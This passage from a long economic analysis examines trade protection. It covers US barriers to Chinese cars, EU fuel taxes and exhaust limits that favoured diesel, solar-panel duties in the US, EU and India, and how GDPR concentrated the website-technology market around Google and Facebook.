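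Critics answer that American firms will fall further behind in that time. Without competition from the best electric cars, they can profit from large petrol models that few people want elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations accepts that tariffs are necessary for now, but warns that permanent tariffs could leave the United States as an isolated market for petrol cars. It would pair temporary protection with subsidies, and require the companies that receive them to pursue ambitious plans to compete at home and abroad.

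Chinese carmakers have become strong competitors. China exported well over a million electric vehicles in 2024, an estimated 40% of the world total. China's BYD is the leading electric brand in Brazil and Thailand, and battery-electric sales in Brazil more than tripled in a year, mostly because of Chinese imports. In China, annual sales of the five biggest foreign brands fell by three million over five years, while those of the five biggest Chinese brands rose by almost five million. GM dropped to sixteenth place there and was losing money on every sale.

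GM's decline in China began before the 100% tariff, in a market that American tariffs do not cover, so such numbers do not prove that protection has failed, although critics sometimes cite them as proof. Toyota and Volkswagen, which come from places with quite different trade policies, have also lost ground to Chinese brands. Nor do the figures show that protection is working, because nobody can observe how American carmakers would have fared in an open market. Falling electric-car sales at home do not settle the matter either. One study expects Americans to buy 800,000 fewer electric vehicles in 2030 than they would have under Biden's policies, but it examines the effect of ending subsidies and loosening pollution rules rather than tariffs.

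For now, the barriers give American carmakers a larger share of the home market but do not increase their share of foreign markets. As a result, businesses that use vehicles, such as taxi and delivery firms, face higher prices and have fewer cars to choose from.

The Japanese precedent offers little support for a complete ban. Defenders of the limits on Japanese cars credit them with bringing new factories and efficient competitors to the United States, but both benefits depended on letting Japanese firms in. The Council on Foreign Relations would consider admitting Chinese manufacturers on similar terms, provided that they share their technology and train American workers. China once required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with local firms for the same purpose, though Chinese companies learned less than it had hoped. The bill in Congress would rule out such arrangements and exclude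 Chinese manufacturers permanently, so its supporters cannot rely on the claim that American carmakers need time to catch up. They have to show that the security benefits or the jobs are worth the cost for every year the ban lasts.

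## European rules that favoured diesel cars

The European Union's fuel taxes and exhaust limits in the 1990s applied to every carmaker, unlike American limits on Japanese and Chinese cars, which apply only to particular countries. But the European rules favoured diesel engines, which European firms sold in large numbers and most foreign firms did not. Miravete, Moral and Thurk (2018), in *Fuel Taxation, Emissions Policy, and Competitive Advantage*, estimated that the rules gave European carmakers as much protection as a tariff of 17–27%, when the official tariff on imported cars was 10.3%.

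### How the rules helped diesel

A diesel engine burns less fuel than a petrol engine and so emits less carbon dioxide, but it emits more nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. In 1989 Volkswagen introduced a turbocharged diesel engine that was quieter and more reliable than earlier ones, and other European firms soon copied it. In Spain, diesels rose from 13% of new cars in 1991 to 54% in 2000.

Diesel had a tax advantage before the new engine appeared. After the 1973 oil crisis, the countries of the European Economic Community agreed on common principles for taxing fuel, with a lower rate for diesel to help hauliers and farmers. In Spain in the 1990s, the tax averaged about 32 euro cents a litre on diesel and 46 on petrol. With better fuel economy and the lower tax, diesel cars went 63% further per euro of fuel than comparable petrol cars.

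Europe's looser exhaust limits also favoured diesels. In 2000 the EU allowed a car to emit 0.81 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, while the American limit was 0.07 grams. The catalytic converters in petrol cars could not adequately control a diesel's nitrogen oxides, and effective equipment went on sale only in the late 2000s. Volkswagen and Mercedes stopped selling diesels in the United States in 1993 and 1994 rather than redesign their engines to meet the stricter limits taking effect there.

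Foreign carmakers were free to sell diesels in Europe, but few people elsewhere wanted diesel cars, so an Asian firm that developed a diesel engine would have had few sales over which to spread the fixed cost. Some, including Toyota, bought diesel engines from European firms instead. Of the 43 diesel models on sale in Spain in 1991, European firms made 42. By 2000 they made 75 out of 95. Asian firms competed mainly with cheap, economical petrol cars, and European petrol cars fell from 84% of the whole market to 37%. Diesels offset most of that loss, so European firms' total share fell only from 97% to 88%.

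### Simulating different rules

Miravete and colleagues used records of almost every new car registered in Spain from 1991 to 2000, broken down by model and engine type. They chose Spain because its drivers took up diesels at about the same rate as Europeans in general. Ford and General Motors count as European in the study because they had long built cars in Europe. Japanese cars from British factories count as imports because they had too little European content to avoid the tariff.

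The model is the same type as the one Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes built to study the limits on Japanese cars. The Spanish model treats the diesel and petrol versions of a car as separate products. It also includes the distance a car travels on a euro of fuel, and a taste for diesel that differs between buyers and can grow over time. By its estimates, diesels brought in 13.5% of European firms' profits in 1991 and 59.3% in 2000.

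The researchers then changed the model's rules, first taxing diesel at the same rate as petrol and then imposing a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides. They had to assume the limit's effects because the equipment needed to meet it did not exist in the 1990s. They assumed it would make diesels 6.8% less fuel-efficient, based on what happened to Volkswagens that had to meet the American limit. For the extra cost of making each diesel, they tried both zero and €3,300. The higher figure comes from the American government's lowest estimate for modifying an existing vehicle. It is probably too high, since building the equipment into a new car should cost less.

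With both changes and the higher manufacturing cost, diesels' share of the 2000 market falls from 53.7% to 37.5%. European firms' profits fall by 16.5%, and the import share rises from 11.8% to 14.3%. If the stricter limit adds nothing to manufacturing costs, European firms' profits still fall by 12.7%, and the import share rises to 13.7%.

### Calculating the tariff equivalent

A tariff equivalent converts that shift towards imports into an import tax. In the model, the price a buyer pays for an imported car is:

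*p* = (*c* + *m*) × (1 + *t*)

Here *c* is the cost of making the car, *m* is the manufacturer's markup and *t* is the tariff. The calculation for 2000 has four steps:

1. Start with the actual market, in which *t* is 10.3% and imports have an 11.8% share.
2. Remove the advantages for diesel. The higher tax and lower fuel efficiency together cut the distance a diesel travels on a euro of fuel by 22.5%, and the cost of making each diesel rises by €3,300.
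3. Let every manufacturer reset its prices and every buyer choose again. The imports' share rises to 14.3%.
4. Raise *t*, working out all the prices and purchases afresh each time, until the imports' share is back at 11.8%. This happens when *t* reaches 25.3%.

The importer of a car worth €10,000 before tax would then owe €2,530 instead of €1,030. The table shows results for selected years and uses the higher cost for the stricter limit.

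| Year | Official tariff | Tariff needed without the fuel tax advantage | Tariff needed without the lenient exhaust limit | Tariff needed without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 18.8% | 21.7% | 21.4% | 23.2% |
| 1993 | 10.3% | 15.0% | 14.1% | 17.1% |
| 1995 | 10.3% | 17.7% | 15.6% | 20.6% |
| 1997 | 10.3% | 18.1% | 15.9% | 22.0% |
| 1999 | 10.3% | 21.7% | 17.9% | 27.4% |
| 2000 | 10.3% | 19.7% | 17.8% | 25.3% |

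The published summary's figure of "two to three times the official rate" is imprecise, since the multiples from 1993 onwards run from about 1.7 to 2.7. These totals include the official tariff, to which the diesel rules added the equivalent of 7 to 17 percentage points.

A rule can be equivalent to a large tariff without keeping out a large number of imports. In 2000 the diesel rules reduced the imports' share by only 2.5 percentage points, or about a sixth. In the model, even this reduction requires a large tariff, partly because many buyers who prefer a particular imported car will pay more for it.

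The estimates also assume that carmakers would have offered the same models under different rules. European firms might instead have improved their petrol cars, in which case the diesel rules protected them less than the study suggests. But to recover the profits they would have lost in 2000, they would have needed to make those cars a third more fuel-efficient, which was probably not feasible at the time. Another simplification may lead the model to understate how much the rules helped European firms. Diesels became more popular during the decade, perhaps because drivers learned how good the new engines were, and stricter rules in 1991 would have slowed that learning by putting fewer diesels on the road.

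### The earlier figure of 20%

An earlier version, Miravete, Moral and Thurk's *Innovation, Emissions Policy, and Competitive Advantage* (2015), put the tariff equivalent at 20% and credited the emissions rules, "not preferential fuel taxes", with the spread of diesels. Their VoxEU article, *Diesel vehicles in Europe* (2015), explains the calculation. They found that removing diesels from the market entirely would raise the imports' share from 11.8% to 19%, and that a 19.6% tariff would bring it back down.

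The 2018 study instead leaves diesels on sale but removes their advantages, and it counts the fuel tax as well as the exhaust limit. It finds that the tax gives more protection than the limit in every year, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

The researchers also changed how they estimated demand. The early versions allowed for carmakers choosing a car's measured features, such as size, together with qualities missing from the data, such as reliability. The published version treats the range of cars as given. Such details greatly affect the results. *Innovation, Emissions Policy, and Competitive Advantage*, a 2016 draft by Miravete, Moral and Thurk, put the equivalent tariff at 13–16% for the exhaust limit alone and 26.5% if diesels disappeared. In that draft, a 1% price rise cut a typical car's sales by almost 6%, compared with about 2.5–4% in the published study. When buyers are less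 sensitive to price, it takes a higher tariff to turn them away from imports.

In all the versions, the rules protected European firms, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The 20% figure and the published range do not measure the same thing.

### Who paid for the protection

Unlike a tariff, the diesel rules made a popular kind of car cheaper to make and run, so most buyers gained. Miravete and colleagues estimate that, under the higher cost assumption, the average consumer in 2000 would have needed €1,136 in compensation for losing both advantages. If the government had replaced them with an equivalent tariff to limit imports, the average consumer would have needed €2,425, even after the extra tariff revenue was returned to consumers.

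These figures leave out the harm from nitrogen oxides, which affected people whether or not they owned a car, and any climate benefit from lower carbon dioxide emissions. That benefit was smaller than the EU had hoped. *European dieselization* (Del Rosal, 2021) reports that total carbon dioxide emissions from EU passenger cars showed no clear fall between 1995 and 2018. New cars became more efficient, but people bought larger ones and drove more. Asian carmakers lost sales too, and governments collected less tax on each litre of diesel than on petrol.

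### Protective effect and protective intent

A rule has a protective effect if it helps domestic firms against foreign ones. It has a protective intent if lawmakers adopted or kept it for that reason. The Spanish study measures the effect, and its authors state that the effect does not prove intent. The distinction also matters for AI rules that apply regardless of origin.

Governments agreed on the principles of the fuel tax 16 years before Volkswagen's new engine, with hauliers and farmers in mind, which suggests that the tax did not begin as protection for carmakers. The exhaust limits fit a European preference for reducing greenhouse gases over smog, and that preference may have had nothing to do with trade.

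Governments may still keep a rule for different reasons than they introduced it. In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming its diesels to cut their emissions only during official tests, and the company admitted it. Volkswagen had also been cheating on European tests since 2004, yet European regulators responded by raising the limit on nitrogen oxides. Miravete and colleagues take this as strong evidence that regulators knew a stricter limit would hurt domestic firms. Miravete (2015) adds that Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, had pressed for a delay to tighter limits. These episodes show politicians sparing their carmakers a cost, which is not quite the same as wanting to keep out foreign cars. They also provide little evidence of why officials set the limits where they did in the 1990s.

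A country could challenge such rules under trade law's necessity test without proving intent. Miravete and colleagues think a challenge would have been hard to win, since the EU could have pointed to the benefits for consumers. The complaining country would also have had to make the unusual argument that Europe's exhaust limit was too lax.

### European carmakers abroad

European carmakers' advantage in diesels did not extend to foreign markets. According to del Rosal, the EU exported 119 million petrol cars to the rest of the world from 1990 to 2016, but only 22 million diesels. The United States imported almost 35 million of the petrol cars and fewer than a million of the diesels. Petrol cars also account for nearly all of the EU's trade surplus in cars. European firms could therefore sell diesels at home and still compete abroad with petrol cars. The trade data cannot show whether those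 petrol cars would have been better if the firms had spent less on diesel engines.

Protection at home also weakened as foreign producers adapted. Over the same period, the EU imported about 13 million diesel cars from Japan, the United States and South Korea. Del Rosal estimates that, allowing for trade agreements and other influences, the EU's imports of diesel cars grew by 254% after 1998 and its exports by 93%. Customs statistics record a car's country of origin, not who owns the factory, so some of the imports may have been European brands.

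The 2015 Volkswagen scandal showed the risk of relying on a technology that suited one region's rules. The company had returned to the American diesel market, where limits were much stricter, and its cars there emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Miravete notes that the EU also cut its limit, by 84% between 2000 and 2014, but emissions on the road fell by only 40%. By 2014 diesels emitted eight times the limit. Weak enforcement had preserved much of the advantage that the earlier, more lenient limit gave them.

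The scandal's effect on European competitiveness is much less clear. Miravete predicted in October 2015 that truly strict limits on nitrogen oxides would destroy European manufacturing jobs and let in more Asian cars. Diesel's share of the European market did shrink, especially after 2016, but that alone does not confirm the rest of the prediction, because European firms could replace their diesels with petrol or electric cars.

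Del Rosal reports that some critics make the broader claim that the bet on diesel kept Europe from developing hybrid and electric cars sooner. This is plausible, because engineers and money devoted to diesels were not available for batteries, but nobody can observe what European firms would have built under different rules.

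## Tariffs and approved-product lists for solar panels

Most solar panels go to businesses, which install them on other people's roofs or run solar farms. Restricting foreign panels therefore raises costs for domestic companies, and in the United States these companies employ many more people than panel factories do. The United States, the European Union and India have all tried to protect their panel makers from Chinese competition. The United States has imposed special duties since 2012. The EU set a minimum price in 2013 and dropped it in 2018. Since 2021, India has restricted many projects to panels on an official list.

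Manufacturers make most solar panels by refining silicon into a very pure form called polysilicon, slicing it into wafers, turning the wafers into cells that generate electricity, and assembling the cells into panels. Each of these four stages can take place in a different country, which has made the trade hard to restrict. Buyers pay by the watt of generating capacity, and a gigawatt is a billion watts.

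### How China built its industry

By 2019 Chinese firms made 63% of the world's panels, and the price of a panel had fallen 91% in 15 years. City governments did much to bring this about by offering manufacturers tax breaks, cheap land, cash and loans. Nahm (2023) finds that Beijing responded to local governments more than it guided them.

Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues measured the effects of these subsidies in *Ray of Hope?* (2025). They searched a database of Chinese laws and found 78 solar subsidy policies, which 43 of the country's 358 cities had adopted by 2020. They compared each group of subsidising cities with a weighted mix of cities that never subsidised solar, choosing the weights so that the two had followed similar paths before the subsidies began. After a city introduced subsidies, its solar firms filed about 64% more patents than the comparison suggests they would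 have without them. The number of firms rose by about 21%, and revenue and exports also grew. Production subsidies had large effects, especially when cities combined them with research subsidies. Subsidies for installing panels had little measurable effect on the local industry.

One city's gain might be another's loss, so the researchers also built a model of the whole country. In that model, the subsidies account for 40–50% of the growth in innovation and revenue, and of the fall in prices. Each $1 of subsidy brought Chinese citizens an estimated $1.65 in benefits, excluding climate effects, and spending more of the same budget on research could have raised that to $5.24. These ratios are probably too high because they count the industry's extra revenue as a benefit, though much of it paid for workers and materials that other industries could have used.

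The effect on foreign firms is more contested. *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (Hart, 2020) argued that subsidised Chinese competition destroyed much of the industry elsewhere, including firms with promising alternative technologies. Andres (2022) studied 4,632 firms in 14 EU countries and found that those more exposed to Chinese imports innovated more. Both could be right, since competition can push some firms to improve and drive others out of business.

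### What a government must prove

A firm dumps a product when it exports it for less than its "normal value", which is usually the price it charges at home. If home prices are missing or unreliable, officials can use the price in another export market, or the cost of production plus a reasonable profit. The dumping margin is:

margin = (normal value − export price) / export price

A firm that sells a panel for $100 at home and $80 abroad has a dumping margin of 25%, even if the panel cost only $60 to make. An import barrier keeps prices high at home, so the firms it protects will often charge less abroad, which can make them look like dumpers.

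Under WTO rules, a government can impose an anti-dumping duty only after establishing that foreign firms are dumping, that the domestic industry is suffering or facing material injury, and that the dumped imports are a cause of that injury. For an anti-subsidy duty, also called a countervailing duty, the government must show that the exporters received subsidies aimed at particular firms or industries. The U.S. International Trade Commission (2026) lists material harm to the establishment of a new industry among its grounds, so an industry that barely exists can also qualify.

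This injury test is easier to meet than the one Ford failed in 1980. Ford was asking for a safeguard, which requires stronger evidence of harm but no proof of unfair trade.

American officials have a good deal of discretion in calculating the margin. They treat China as a non-market economy, so they set aside Chinese costs and estimate normal value from costs in a third country, and the result depends on which country they pick. Firms that do not establish their independence from the Chinese state face a much higher rate. In 2012 the anti-dumping rate was 18% for Trina Solar, 32% for Suntech and 250% for any company that officials had not listed by name.

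### American duties since 2012

The American case began in 2011 with a petition from SolarWorld, a German-owned company that was then the largest panel maker in the United States. The duties that followed applied to Chinese cells, so Chinese firms bought cells from Taiwan and kept assembling panels in China. New duties in 2014 closed that loophole, and Chinese manufacturers moved production to South-East Asia.

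Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues (2026) traced these moves in *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs*, using quarterly records of each manufacturer's output by country. The share of Chinese firms' production outside China rose from 5% in 2012 to 20% in 2019. To check whether the duties were responsible, they compared Chinese firms that had obtained their own duty rates, mainly because they sold to America, with Chinese firms that had not. The firms with their own rates expanded abroad much more. Customs records also fit this account. The duties brought in less than $7 million in 2013 and more than $600 million in 2016, but less than $60 million in 2017.

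In the study's model, making a panel in China cost about two-thirds as much as in the United States, and making it elsewhere in Asia cost about three-quarters as much. If the American cost is $100, a duty of about 12% on Chinese panels raises their cost from $67 to $75, the same as in the rest of Asia. Any higher duty moves production to countries such as Malaysia or Vietnam rather than to the United States. To bring production to the United States, the government would need a tariff of about 33% on panels from all other countries.

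The safeguard tariff of 2018 came close to that. It started at 30%, fell by five percentage points a year and covered nearly all important exporters. One of the firms that asked for it, Suniva, had a Chinese majority owner. Panel assembly in America increased, but mostly because foreign companies opened factories there. Those factories could use imported cells, since the first 2.5 gigawatts brought into the country each year were exempt from the tariff. American production of cells and wafers did not grow, and output at most of the older panel factories kept falling. President Biden extended the tariff in 2022, and it expired in February 2026.

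In 2025 the United States imposed anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, with combined rates above 3,500% for some Cambodian firms that had stopped cooperating with the investigation. Production had already begun to move again. U.S. Department of Commerce figures show that imports of cells and panels from Laos rose from nothing in 2022 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2024. By 2025 India, Indonesia and Laos supplied about two-thirds of America's solar imports, according to pv magazine USA's *Commerce sets preliminary anti-dumping duties on solar imports* (2026).

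American manufacturers also petitioned against solar imports from India, Indonesia and Laos. AsiaOne's *US Commerce Department finalises steep duties on solar imports* (2026) gives the final rates for India as 123% for dumping and 126% for subsidies. In October 2026 the trade commission found that the imports had injured American producers, and the Commerce Department then ordered the duties. DiGangi's *Solar imports from India, Indonesia, Laos injured US manufacturers* (2026) reports that the manufacturers' lawyer said the decision closed a route that many Chinese-owned companies had used.

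A broader US measure was due to start on 4 December 2026. Shanghai Metals Market's *US Finalizes Section 232 Measures on Polysilicon* (2026) describes minimum import prices for all four stages of production, including 22 cents a watt for cells and 38 cents for panels, and a 15% tariff on wafers, cells and panels from most countries. In 2024, cells and panels from Laos entered the United States at an average of about 18 cents a watt. Because the minimum prices apply to every country, manufacturers have much less to gain from moving production.

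### Prices, installations and jobs

Gerarden and colleagues compared American panel prices with those in nine other markets. American prices rose relative to the others by about 10% after the 2014 duties and about 20% after the 2018 tariffs. Because only the United States imposed these duties, other changes specific to the American market could also explain the increases, so the researchers also modelled the market.

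In the model, manufacturers sell identical panels and each decides how many to ship to America. A firm with a larger market share holds back more, because extra panels would lower the price of everything it sells. This gives the firm's cost per watt, *c*, from the market price *p* and its market share *s*:

*c* = *p* × (1 − *s* / 1.44)

The figure 1.44 comes from the study's estimate that a 1% price rise cuts panel sales by 1.44%. A firm with 15% of the market would therefore have costs of about 90% of the price. Once the researchers knew each firm's costs, they could calculate what the firms would have shipped without the duties.

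The table shows the estimated effect of the duties on the United States from 2014 to 2020. The last column gives the estimate for a case in which the government did not subsidise solar power and solar power did not reduce pollution.

| | Actual subsidies, counting local pollution | No subsidies or pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Panel buyers | −$6.9 billion | −$5.5 billion |
| American producers | +$1.6 billion | +$0.8 billion |
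| Tariff revenue | +$4.2 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| Subsidies the government did not have to pay | +$10.1 billion | none |
| Local air pollution | −$27.8 billion | none |
| Total | −$18.8 billion | −$2.7 billion |

Most of the $18.8 billion loss is the harm from burning more fossil fuel, which is also the least certain item. Some states require utilities to buy a fixed share of renewable power, so expensive panels there may have led to more wind farms rather than more coal. Excluding pollution, the first column would show a gain of $9 billion because the duties discouraged subsidized purchases, a saving the government could also have made by cutting the subsidy.

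The duties created an estimated 106,000 job-years in factories and eliminated 434,000 in installation. A job-year is one person's work for a year, so that is roughly 15,000 more factory jobs and 62,000 fewer installation jobs at any one time. Factory jobs paid better, but total wages in the industry fell by $13.6 billion. Some would-be installers would have found work elsewhere, which the estimate does not account for.

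*The Incidence of the U.S.-China Solar Trade War* (Houde and Wang, 2024) studies home solar systems using records of individual installations from 2012 to 2018. Its model includes the local installers who buy panels from manufacturers and sell complete systems to households. The paper estimates that demand would have been 24.7% higher without the duties on Chinese panels. In a sample covering about a fifth of residential capacity, the duties cost households $413 million and installers $342 million, while American manufacturers gained less than $9 million and the government collected $508 million.

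Houde and Wang estimate that the price of a system with Chinese panels rose by $1.16 for each $1 of duty. The increase can exceed the duty because many installers face little local competition and can add their own margin to a higher panel cost. Gerarden and colleagues found that panel prices rose by only 0.44% for each 1% increase in the average tariff after 2014, and by 0.67% after 2018. These results are compatible because one measures system prices and the other panel prices, and because Gerarden and colleagues allow for firms moving production to avoid the duties. Houde and Wang's main estimates assume that Chinese firms paid the full official rates. When they halve the rates to allow for avoidance, the losses fall by about half, but buyers still pay $1.16 for each $1 of duty.

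Chinese firms avoided the tariffs by moving production, which weakened the protection for American producers but also limited total US losses. Gerarden and colleagues estimate that if the firms had been unable to move, American producers would have gained 25% more, but the total US loss would have been $23.8 billion instead of $18.8 billion. A duty based on who owns a factory, rather than where it is, could have an effect similar to preventing firms from moving. The bill to ban Chinese-linked cars also targets ownership.

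### Europe's minimum price

The EU's investigation also followed a complaint led by SolarWorld. It covered €21 billion of annual imports and was the EU's largest ever. In 2013 the EU and China agreed that exporters could sell up to about 7 gigawatts a year without paying duties averaging almost 48%, as long as they charged at least 56 euro cents a watt.

Like Japanese carmakers under the export restraint, Chinese exporters kept the difference between the minimum and market prices, which would be 11 cents a watt at a market price of 45 cents. The EU accepted this partly to avoid a trade war, since China had begun investigating European wine and polysilicon. As world prices fell, the minimum burdened buyers more. Several large Chinese manufacturers left the agreement and supplied Europe from factories in other countries.

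European law, unlike American anti-dumping law, requires officials to consider the interests of users and consumers as well as producers before they impose or extend duties. In 2017 installers and many national governments opposed a long extension, and the European Commission settled for 18 months instead of the usual five years. SolarWorld filed for insolvency that year, despite four years of protection. When the measures expired in September 2018, the Commission decided that having cheap panels to meet Europe's renewable energy targets mattered more than protecting what remained of the industry.

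EU installations roughly doubled in 2019, to more than 16 gigawatts, partly because panels were cheaper and partly because the EU's 2020 deadline for renewable energy was approaching. Andres found that the European firms with the strongest record of innovation became less innovative after the trade dispute began. This casts doubt on the idea that the minimum price gave them time to develop better products, although other things also changed in those years.

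Nearly all the EU's imported panels now come from China, but the EU has not brought back the minimum price. It has turned to public purchasing instead. The Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 requires governments to apply criteria other than price, such as diversity of supply, to part of the renewable capacity they auction. This favours alternative suppliers in some projects, while other buyers can still choose the cheapest panel.

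### India's approved list

India first tried to protect its panel makers openly, by requiring some solar projects to use Indian cells and panels. The United States challenged the requirement at the WTO and won in 2016. India argued that governments may favour local products in their own purchases, but the judges rejected this defence because the Indian government was buying electricity rather than panels.

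In 2019 India's renewable energy ministry created the Approved List of Models and Manufacturers, officially to ensure quality. It works in four steps:

1. A manufacturer must obtain a certificate from the Bureau of Indian Standards showing that each model has passed safety and performance tests.
2. It must then apply to the ministry, which sends inspectors to the factory to check that it can make what it claims.
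3. The ministry adds the approved models and the factory's capacity to the list.
4. Developers of government-backed projects, including those that sell power to state electricity companies, may use only listed panels.

The inspection requirement makes the registration an import barrier, because a foreign factory cannot join the list until Indian officials visit and approve it. Testing alone would keep out bad panels from any country, and many Chinese manufacturers had already obtained Indian certificates. The first list, in March 2021, named only factories in India, and Chinese manufacturers stayed off it in the following years. Although the order formally applies to all manufacturers, it has worked as a restriction based on origin. Since an unlisted panel cannot be used in these projects at any price, the rule is more restrictive than the 40% import duty on panels that India added in 2022.

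WTO members could question the list under the necessity test, since India could have accepted inspections by foreign auditors. India could reply that it needs to verify factories itself.

Developers soon ran short of approved panels, so the government suspended the list in March 2023 and reinstated it in April 2024. India then installed almost 24 gigawatts of solar capacity in a year, up from 15 the year before, so the list did not stop the market from growing. But many of those projects had exemptions from before the suspension, and Indian factories could still assemble cheap Chinese cells. The government scheduled a second list, for cells, to take effect in June 2026, and plans one for wafers in 2028. Each extension protects another stage of production and raises costs for the Indian companies at the next stage.

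### New factories, exports and security of supply

India offers the strongest evidence that a barrier can attract factories. The manufacturing capacity on its approved list grew from about 8 gigawatts in 2021 to 100 in 2025, much more than the country installs in a year. The government also subsidized production, so the list does not explain all of the growth. Some foreign companies have also benefited, as the British restraint on Japanese cars would suggest. First Solar, an American company, has a listed factory in India.

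America's panel-making capacity expanded most after 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act introduced a subsidy of 7 cents per watt for panels made in the country. Capacity grew about fivefold to more than 50 gigawatts by early 2025. Tariffs on foreign panels were in force throughout, and their supporters can fairly argue that new factories needed both the tariffs and the subsidy. Amanda Mayoral of the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for domestic producers, told the trade commission in 2022 that imports were forcing solar firms to lay off workers or close. She warned in *The Importance of Tariffs on the U.S. Solar Market* that removing the tariffs would make this worse.

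Gerarden and colleagues replaced the tariffs in their model with the 7-cent subsidy. The subsidy added 59,000 job-years in factories and, by making panels slightly cheaper, 6,000 in installation. It cost the government about $0.5 billion, and the country as a whole broke even. A subsidy that cost the government the same amount but covered panels made anywhere produced a gain of $0.6 billion, mostly through cleaner air.

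The factory job estimates look too high, however. At 7 cents a watt, the $0.4 billion in direct payments would cover about 6 gigawatts of panels, and the $3.6 billion in extra wages would roughly equal the total sale price of those panels. If the same method also overstated the factory jobs that tariffs created, the tariffs' net effect on employment was even worse.

The model leaves out learning, on which the infant-industry argument depends. The Jain Family Institute's *A Tale of Two Solar Technologies* (2024) offers some evidence of it. Economists measure learning by how much costs fall each time cumulative capacity doubles. For thin-film panels, which use little or no silicon and are First Solar's speciality, this rate rose from 15% in 2010–18 to 38% in 2019–22. But it also rose from 18% to 34% for ordinary silicon panels, most of which America imported. Gerarden and colleagues conclude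 that the tariffs largely failed to create a domestic industry, given how few cells and wafers American factories made.

First Solar's products are exempt from the silicon duties, but the company belongs to the group that petitioned for duties on imports from India, Indonesia and Laos. Those duties raise its rivals' costs but not its own. Two other members of the group, Hanwha Qcells and Mission Solar, have South Korean owners. *US polysilicon tariff offers boost to Korean solar makers* (Lee, 2026) predicts that Korean companies will also gain from the new price floors.

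Security of supply is a separate argument, and it could justify a policy that loses money. China dominates every stage of production and could cut off exports. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues accept the concern but consider it less serious than dependence on foreign oil. Cars stop within weeks if oil stops arriving, but installed panels keep working for decades. A panel embargo would halt new construction, leaving a country some time to build factories or find other suppliers. The early American duties did little for security because they moved the last stages of production to South-East Asia while China continued to make most of the wafers. The 2026 price floors cover polysilicon and wafers too. The White House also points to polysilicon's use in computer chips and defence, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US unveils 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products*, which is a better reason to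 protect polysilicon than to make rooftop panels expensive.

Protection has so far produced few successful exporters. India's shipments to the United States grew tenfold between 2022 and 2024, to 2.3 gigawatts, but nearly all its panel exports went there, while the country was shutting out Chinese competitors. The Indian shipments entered at about 35 cents a watt, roughly twice the average for cells and panels from Laos, though the mix of products may differ. The 2026 duties have made the American market much harder to reach, and in most other countries Indian firms will have to compete with Chinese ones on price.

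American panel makers also sell mainly at home. Polysilicon was once a strong American export, but China answered the 2012 duties with tariffs on it. America's share of world polysilicon production capacity fell from 50% in 2005 to less than 2% in 2024, according to White House figures in Deccan Chronicle's *US Unveils 15% Tariff on Key Material for Solar Panels and Microchips* (2026). China's own expansion would have reduced that share anyway, but the retaliation cut American producers off from their most important customers.

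## What Europe's data protection law did to competition

The European Union began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018, and researchers have measured its economic effects more thoroughly than those of any other digital law. It limits what organisations may do with personal data, which includes names, email addresses and the identifiers that websites use to recognise a visitor's browser. Unlike India's list of approved solar panels, the law gives no preference to local products. It applies to every firm in the EU and to any foreign firm that offers goods or services to people there. Its burden was still uneven, and in the market for website technology the firms that gained on their competitors were Google and Facebook, both American.

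### Duties and fines

A company that handles personal data needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent. It must protect the data, keep records of what it does with them, assess the risks of sensitive projects, report breaches to a regulator, and answer people who ask to see, correct or delete their data. Many companies must also appoint a data protection officer.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues divide the costs of these duties into fixed and variable in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024). A data protection officer costs about the same however much data the firm holds, while the cost of security and of answering requests grows with the amount of data. Surveys they cite estimate that compliance costs from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest firms. A large firm can easily have hundreds of times the revenue of a smaller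 one, so a compliance cost about 40 times as high would take a smaller share of its revenue.

The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. A company that earns €1 billion a year, €50 million of it in Europe, risks a fine of up to €40 million, or 80% of its European revenue. If it earned the full €1 billion in Europe, the same fine would be only 4% of its European revenue. The law is also vague about what firms must do. For example, it requires "appropriate" security measures but leaves each firm to judge what is appropriate to its risks. Firms that can't be sure they have complied, and could lose a great deal if they haven't, have good reason to do more than the law requires.

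### Websites kept Google and dropped its competitors

Most websites rely on outside suppliers to sell their advertising space, count their visitors or play their videos. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts these suppliers directly and often sends them an identifier from a cookie, a small file on the visitor's device. Anyone who records these contacts can see which suppliers a site uses.

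Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, counted the suppliers used by 27,303 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They scanned each home page just before the enforcement deadline and 13 more times by the end of 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. Within a week of the deadline, the average number of suppliers per site fell 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4, with three-quarters of that drop coming within days. The average number of advertising suppliers fell 24%.

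To see whether large or small suppliers lost more, the researchers used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms give an index of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. A supplier's market share is its share of all the links between websites and suppliers. The last column of the table gives the percentage of sites that kept the leading supplier, out of those that had used both it and a competitor and had dropped one of them a week after the deadline.

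| Type of supplier | Index before | One week after | End of 2018 | Leading supplier | Sites that kept the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 | Google | 98.9% |
| Hosting and code | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 | Google | 74.3% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 | Google | 93.5% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 | Facebook | 87.2% |
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 | | |

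The concentration index for all suppliers rose by 17% in the first week. Google's share of all links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Concentration among the remaining suppliers fell by 6%, so Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Both companies lost customers, but their competitors lost more. The share of the sites using Facebook's technology, for instance, fell from about 50% to 45%.

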